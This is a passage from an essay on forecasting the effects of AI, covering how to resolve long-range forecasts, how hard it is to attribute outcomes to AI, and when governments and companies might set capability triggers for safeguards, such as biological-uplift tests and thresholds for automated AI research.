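The rewritten forecast would not be fully settled until 2045. By then the forecaster may have retired, and a government that wanted advice in 2020 would already have made its decision. Early indicators provide partial evidence sooner, but each relies on an assumption. For example, more papers about a protein are encouraging only if they lead to drugs. Forecasters should score the indicators as they come in and keep the final question open, even though few people will have much reason to maintain it for 25 years.

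Establishing the cause is even harder. If regulators approve 75 drugs a year in the 2040s, the cause might be gene editing, looser rules or higher spending. McCaslin and colleagues faced a similar problem with extinction, and defined it to cover events that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" substantial involvement of AI in the year before. Such a rule makes the question clearer, but someone still has to judge what would have happened without AI. Karger and colleagues asked people to make that judgement directly. In the rapid scenario, respondents attributed about half of the predicted fall in labour force participation to AI, or roughly 10 million jobs, but no one will be able to look up the correct figure in 2050.

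It is better to choose a comparison before the results come in. The protein questions, for example, compare proteins with and without an experimental structure. A change that reaches everyone at once may have no good comparison, in which case it is more honest to forecast only the total, without claiming a cause.

### When to act before the effects appear

Some decisions have to be made before a milestone's effects appear. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a government that waited for an attack would act too late. AI companies therefore use *capability triggers*, which are abilities that require stronger safeguards as soon as a model has them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers have named in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds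 create and use biological weapons.

The case for acting when a capability appears depends on how the lag between the capability and serious harm compares with the time a response takes. Suppose safeguards take a year to put in place, and there is a 30% chance that serious harm would begin within a year of the capability. A government that starts work when the capability appears has a 70% chance of having safeguards in place before any serious harm begins, while one that waits for the first harm will have them a year after it.

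Waiting makes more sense for slower effects. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety and security measures should respond to capabilities, while policies on jobs and education can follow observed changes in the labour market. Retraining truck drivers in 2016 because driverless cars seemed close would have prepared many of them to leave a job that still had openings ten years later.

A capability trigger still assumes that the ability would lead to harm if nobody acted. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test that checks part of this assumption. Beginners attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate. This is a better proxy for the danger than a written biology exam, but it leaves out obstacles such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police.

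A trigger for automated AI research is harder to set because the danger may build up gradually. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed many ways to measure this automation, but that the proposal it discusses doesn't clearly define when automation becomes excessive. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, but companies could count that share in several ways, as they do with code. Other recent proposals would limit the computing power available for research on new capabilities, or require a delay before a company may use a new model in its own research. Those rules are easier to apply, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger.

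False alarms can also lead to safeguards that delay useful products, and people may ignore later warnings if earlier ones came to nothing. A company or government could reduce these harms by setting a review date along with each trigger and listing the evidence that would justify relaxing the safeguards. Repeated tests in which the model gave beginners no real help would be better evidence than a year without incidents. Such a year would not be enough by itself, since the safeguards may be the reason for it.
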